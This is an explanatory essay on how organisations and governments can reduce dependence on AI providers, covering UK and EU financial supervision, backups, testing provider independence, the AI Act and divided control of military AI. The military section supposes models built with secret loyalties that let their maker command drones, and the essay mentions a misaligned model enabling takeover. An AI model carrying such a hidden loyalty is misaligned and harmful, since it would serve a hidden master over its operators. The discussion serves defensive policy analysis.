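An organisation can prepare to lose its AI provider without first deciding how likely a takeover is. Finance offers some of the best evidence of how well organisations prepare, because regulators already expect firms to plan for a supplier's failure. In October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published a survey of 196 British financial firms. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that outside suppliers provided 53 per cent of the AI systems that firms rated most important, up from 35 per cent in 2024.

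The three largest model suppliers accounted for 54 per cent of the relationships that UK financial firms reported, and the three largest cloud companies for 79 per cent, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Firms described many cloud services as both highly critical and difficult to replace, but only a minority had tested an exit plan. In the 2024 survey, the top three's shares were 44 per cent for models and 73 per cent for cloud (Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024)). However, the respondents and the questions changed between the surveys, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), so the trend is less certain than the current level.

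### Backups for an outage

A firm can prepare to change providers by putting a layer of its own software between its work and the model. The layer sends each request to one provider and can redirect it to another. In September 2026 the two regulators published findings on how firms use AI in cyberdefence. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience* reports that such layers can make it easier to switch tools, and that firms thought the value they got depended less on the model than on the tools, data and controls around it.

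If that is also true of other work, a firm already owns much of what it would need after switching providers. It should keep its prompts, records and any fine-tuning examples somewhere the provider doesn't control. It also needs past cases with known answers. A hospital with 2,000 old referrals, each marked with the correct urgency, can quickly find out whether a new model is good enough. The drawbacks are that engineers have to maintain prompts for two models, and that a fault in the software that switches between them can cut the hospital off from both.

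A backup that nobody uses may not work when it is needed. If the hospital's main service is down for 88 hours a year and an untested backup fails to start half the time, the hospital is without a model for about 44 hours a year. That is more than four times the 9.5 hours in the earlier example, where two working services shared a tenth of their downtime. Testing the switch to the backup could therefore help more than finding a more independent provider.

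Form3, a payments company, avoids depending on a single cloud provider by running live payments on several clouds at once. The company says this keeps payments moving when one cloud has trouble (The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*). Form3 has to pay for enough spare capacity to take over the work of a failed cloud.

An open-weight model can also serve as a backup. The hospital can test one on the old referrals and keep it ready. But if it rents the chips from the cloud company that hosts its main service, one failure at that company can stop both. Somebody also has to install any fixes for the stored model.

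Going back to human work protects against faults that all the models share, if staff stay in practice. Suppose a team ranks 100 referrals a day with the model and 40 without it. If the team works without the model one day in 20 to stay in practice, it loses 60 referrals every 20 days, or 3 per cent of its output. Suppose also that the model fails for a month once in 20 years. A practised team would still rank 40 referrals a day that month, while an unpractised team might rank none. Over the 20 years, practice would save only about 0.17 per cent of output, so it loses about 18 times as much work as it saves.

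Practice days are still worthwhile if a referral missed during the long outage does more than 18 times as much harm as one delayed on a practice day. That is plausible when nobody can pick out the urgent cases for a month. But a manager who looks only at output would cancel practice days, and a hospital that kept them would look less efficient than its neighbours. Requiring them at every hospital would remove that disadvantage.

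In October 2026 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) described good and poor practice with AI. It said that financial firms should stress-test their systems, keep fallback options and understand any reliance on a single model (The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026)).

### Testing whether two providers are independent

A customer with two contracts may still depend on one data centre, or on two models that make the same mistakes, and few customers know enough about the systems they buy to tell. In the British survey, 77 per cent of firms reported deep knowledge of the AI systems they had built themselves, but only 24 per cent reported it for systems from outside suppliers. For the most important outside systems, 81 per cent relied on the supplier's assurances and the contract.

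The simplest check is to ask each provider which clouds, data centres and network companies it uses, and to require notice of changes. Providers may refuse, or may not know which dependencies their own suppliers share. The Bank of England convenes a group of financial firms and other experts that is working on ways to make this supply chain more transparent. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members complained that suppliers often change their services at short notice. They also noted that AI agents built on different models could still fail together because they share other dependencies.

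A buyer can also look for shared causes of outages by sending both services a small test request every minute and comparing the results. Suppose each service has 30 three-hour outages a year. If the outages start at random times, an outage of one service will overlap with an outage of the other about 0.6 times a year. Four or more overlaps in a year would happen by chance only about once in 270 years, so they would strongly suggest a shared cause.

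But two services that fail at the same time might not share infrastructure. Both could fail more often on weekday mornings because that is when people use them, or one could be overloaded when the other fails and its users switch over. A year without joint failures is also weak evidence of safety. If a shared data centre fails once in ten years, a buyer who watches for one year will probably see nothing.

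The hospital can also use the 2,000 old referrals to test for shared mistakes. Suppose each model gets 200 of them wrong. If the errors are independent, both models will be wrong on about 20. If both are wrong on 90, the second model catches only 110 of the first one's mistakes, instead of about 180. The hospital doesn't need to know whether the overlap comes from shared training data or from hard referrals, because the second model helps just as little either way.

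Such a test is much less informative about rare disasters. If both models miss a dangerous referral in 0.15 per cent of cases, a sample of 2,000 has about a 5 per cent chance of containing no such miss. At that rate, a health service that handled 100,000 referrals a year would miss about 150 dangerous ones. Testers can do better by inventing awkward cases, such as dates in unusual formats, but they can only include the cases they think of.

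Several providers can also be subject to the same government. Being able to choose among American providers would not protect a non-American bank from an order like the one that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, but running an open-weight model on its own machines would. The trade body techUK argues that British finance can be "sovereign" without owning its technology, as long as it has capability, control and choice. That is reasonable for most failures, since a British model can break as easily as an American one.

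### Supervising the suppliers that many firms share

A bank cannot see how many others use its provider, and it has little reason to pay to reduce the risk to all of them. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, addresses both problems. Financial firms must keep a register of their contracts for digital services. Those contracts must also cover continuity, moving data elsewhere, termination, audits and subcontractors, as Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* explains.

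The EU's three financial supervisory authorities then combine the registers to find critical suppliers. They consider how many firms rely on each supplier, how important those firms and the functions it supports are, and how hard the supplier would be to replace (Libnanews' *Banks*). They published their first list on 18 November 2025 (ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025)). It contains 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

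Technology suppliers that the European Supervisory Authorities list as critical face annual risk analyses, reporting duties and inspections. According to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*, about 30 supervisors oversee them, fewer than two for each company, though national authorities also contribute people. The supervisors can make recommendations to a supplier, but each bank remains responsible for keeping its own operations running.

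By early December 2026 the EU had not designated any company that mainly sells AI, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, for joint oversight by financial supervisors. Marc Andries, who directs this oversight, said that AI companies were likely to meet the criteria in future but gave no date, according to CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*. Google and Microsoft also sell access to AI models, so supervisors may be able to examine some AI services through them.

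Supervisors have more difficulty reaching companies further down the supply chain. On the day the EU published its list, a fault at a networking company made several of OpenAI's websites unreachable. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) cites that day's outages as a sign that financial firms rely heavily on their suppliers' suppliers. It suggests that supervisors could reach some of these indirect suppliers by checking how the listed companies subcontract.

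Britain took longer. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had monitored the risk since 2017 and concluded in 2021 that reliance on a few suppliers could threaten stability without more direct oversight (HM Treasury (2024)). Parliament created powers for such oversight in 2023. In April 2026 Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee of MPs, complained that they were still "sitting unused" (CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*).

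The Treasury designated the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties from 13 July 2026. It added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 in November, bringing the total to nine. None is mainly an AI developer. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026) reports that the Treasury Committee thinks specific AI firms may need designation too. Adding an AI firm should take much less than nine years now that the law exists.

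Regulators can require designated companies to rehearse disruptions, report incidents in stages, assess themselves and accept outside reviews (Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*). But this oversight covers only the resilience of the systemic services these companies supply to finance. A model that stayed online but misread every date would be a difficult case for it.

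It is too early to say whether either regime works. Google Cloud had an outage in October 2026 that affected several European financial firms for hours, and Microsoft had one in November that lasted 24 hours. Both companies had been on the EU's list for about a year. The outages show that designation doesn't prevent failures, but recovery might have been slower without it.

National Law Review's *ESAs Publish First Report on Major ICT-Related Incidents Under DORA* counts 3,383 major incidents in EU finance in 2025, about 0.18 per firm. The main causes were system failures and outside events, including failures at suppliers. About a third of the incidents affected more than one country, and many had limited direct effect on customers. With these figures as a baseline, later reports could show whether AI providers are becoming a common cause of such incidents, provided that supervisors record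 which provider was involved.

The Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the major economies, has studied the same problem but can only make recommendations. Its November 2024 report on AI listed dependence on third parties, and concentration among them, as a leading vulnerability. A follow-up in October 2025 found that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI adoption and lacked good data.

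### The AI Act's definition of systemic risk

The EU's AI Act covers models in every sector, but it judges systemic risk mainly by the computation used in training, not by how much others depend on a model. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) object that a small model built into critical infrastructure might escape these duties, while a very large one that few people use would not. Regulators can also consider other criteria, but Hacker and colleagues think the Act's definition still ties systemic risk to the most advanced models.

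They prefer the approach of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which applies its strictest duties to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A similar test for AI could count the hospitals, banks and ministries that rely on a model. That test would still miss the risk of several models failing together, which Hacker and colleagues distinguish from the failure of one widely used model. If five models each had a fifth of the market and all learned from the same flawed data, an inspector who examined them one at a time might find no systemic risk in any of them.

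The AI Act's threshold suits the danger of biological weapons better than it suits dependence, because a model that could help someone make such a weapon is dangerous even if it has only one user. Regulators therefore need one measure of what a model can do and another of how many organisations would have to stop work without it. DORA's registers come close to providing the second for finance, but collecting the same information across the whole economy would be a considerable burden.

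### Dividing control of military AI

Supervisors who check that an AI service stays online would not stop its owner from using it to seize power. Forethought's 2025 coup report therefore proposes that governments buy military AI from several providers and that no one person be allowed to direct enough of it to stage a coup. Both remain proposals, and no government is known to have formally capped how much military AI one person may direct.

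An army needs to limit both how many of its armed drones depend on one supplier or model and how many obey one person, because the two limits protect against different people. Suppose an army has 10,000 armed drones from five companies, but all of them obey one general. Having several suppliers helps against a company that has built a secret loyalty into its drones, but not against the general. If ten officers instead each command 1,000 drones that run on the same model, no officer can act alone, but whoever built a secret loyalty into that model could control all 10,000. Even with both limits, the drones that an attacker doesn't control must be able to resist an illegal attack instead of standing aside.

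Buying drones from five companies and dividing command both have military drawbacks. The drones have to work together, and any shared software that connects them could become a new single point of failure. Divided command can slow decisions, so an army at war will be tempted to suspend it, and war would also give a leader who wanted more power the best excuse to do so.

Buying from several providers can also weaken a company's power to check a government. If one company refuses to let its models be used for repression, the government can switch to another supplier. After Anthropic refused some military uses in early 2026, several rivals were eager to replace it. Forethought proposes that all developers adopt rules against helping with coups, which would remove the advantage of switching. But governments would enforce those rules through laws and contracts, and the head of government may be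 the person the rules need to restrain.

Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections. It argues that some would survive, such as restrictions built into the technology, and that a leader who never sees a clear opportunity might never try. It also wants developers to audit models for secret loyalties and to adopt security that even their own senior executives can't bypass. These measures are useful regardless of the number of providers.

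The report's advice against a single centralised AI project has an exception where centralisation is necessary to reduce other risks. A government could use this exception to justify almost any merger by citing a foreign rival or the danger of theft. The exception would be safer if the legislature decided in advance which risks counted and someone outside the project judged whether a merger would reduce them.

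### Expiry dates and review clauses

A government can also put expiry dates on laws and contracts, so that those who want to keep them have to make the case for renewing them. The US Constitution, for example, forbids Congress to fund an army for more than two years at a time. Congress has still kept a standing army for most of the country's history, because it has continued to want one.

The value of a review depends on whether it can stop the use of a system. Suppose a ministry uses a harmful AI system and reviews it every three years. If each review has a 20 per cent chance of ending the system's use, the chance that the ministry still uses it after ten reviews is about 11 per cent. If each review has only a 2 per cent chance, because nobody can imagine working without the system, the chance that it is still in use rises to about 82 per cent.

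Reliance lowers that chance. Like the bank that let its fraud team shrink, a ministry whose staff are out of practice may be better off renewing when the review comes. To avoid this, the ministry could have its staff handle a random sample of claims without the model for a month before each review. If they couldn't, it would have to retrain them before extending the contract.

Retained staff could also object to an abuse, a kind of influence that Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose. But they could do this only if they regularly saw real cases. A reserve team that practised on old files in another building would keep its skills, but it would not notice if the ministry began to reject valid claims.

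Expiry dates do little against someone who already has decisive power, who can ignore or repeal them. They are more useful against gradual drift and against leaders who have not yet secured their position. They can also do harm if they apply to the wrong rules. For example, a limit on how many drones one officer may command should not lapse because a divided parliament fails to renew it.

### Where the measures conflict

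Open weights make customers less dependent, but nobody can withdraw them from use as Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. If a developer finds a dangerous ability or a hidden loyalty in an open-weight model, it can publish a warning and a corrected version, but the old copies will keep working.

The conflict is milder for a backup than for a main system. A hospital's backup has to rank referrals, but it doesn't need the latest model's skill at breaking into computers. An older open-weight model may be good enough, and keeping a copy adds little danger because the weights are already public. For more capable models, a provider could deposit the weights with a trusted third party, which would release them to essential services only if the provider failed. The third party would then be another target for thieves.

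More providers may also mean more racing and less care over safety. But a customer can reduce its dependence on its main provider without adding a competitor at the frontier. A second data centre, a different network company, an older model and a trained team all help, and none of them gives a leading developer much reason to hurry. Paying for a new company to build the most advanced models is riskier, especially if one misaligned model would be enough for a takeover.

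A faulty security update can disable both the main system and the backup if they receive it on the same day. Updating the backup two weeks later would expose most such faults first, but it would leave known weaknesses in the backup open to attackers in the meantime. Denis Beau of the Bank of France has suggested that regulators might eventually set deadlines for installing security fixes, because AI finds weaknesses faster. A short deadline would leave less time to discover that a fix was faulty.

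Supervision could also increase the concentration it is meant to make safer. Companies the EU has not designated can apply to join its regime, and Andries said AI companies were interested. If banks treat supervision as a mark of quality, they may move towards the few supervised providers, and smaller rivals may struggle to pay for compliance. Supervisors could use the registers they already collect to watch for this.

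Governments also want firms to adopt AI quickly. The day after Britain's first designations took effect, the UK government published its *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026), which calls scaling up AI a "strategic imperative" for growth and competitiveness. Firms expect their exposure to increase. In the October survey, 40 per cent rated dependence on critical suppliers as a high or severe concern, and 63 per cent expected to do so within one to three years.

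British financial firms seem to have kept people in charge of most decisions so far. Although 80 per cent of the firms that answered the full survey used AI agents, only 2 per cent had given any of them broad autonomy. The Financial Policy Committee said in April 2026 that firms had not yet deployed advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, but that this could change rapidly. Fallbacks cost less to arrange now, while a bank still employs people who can check payments without a model.
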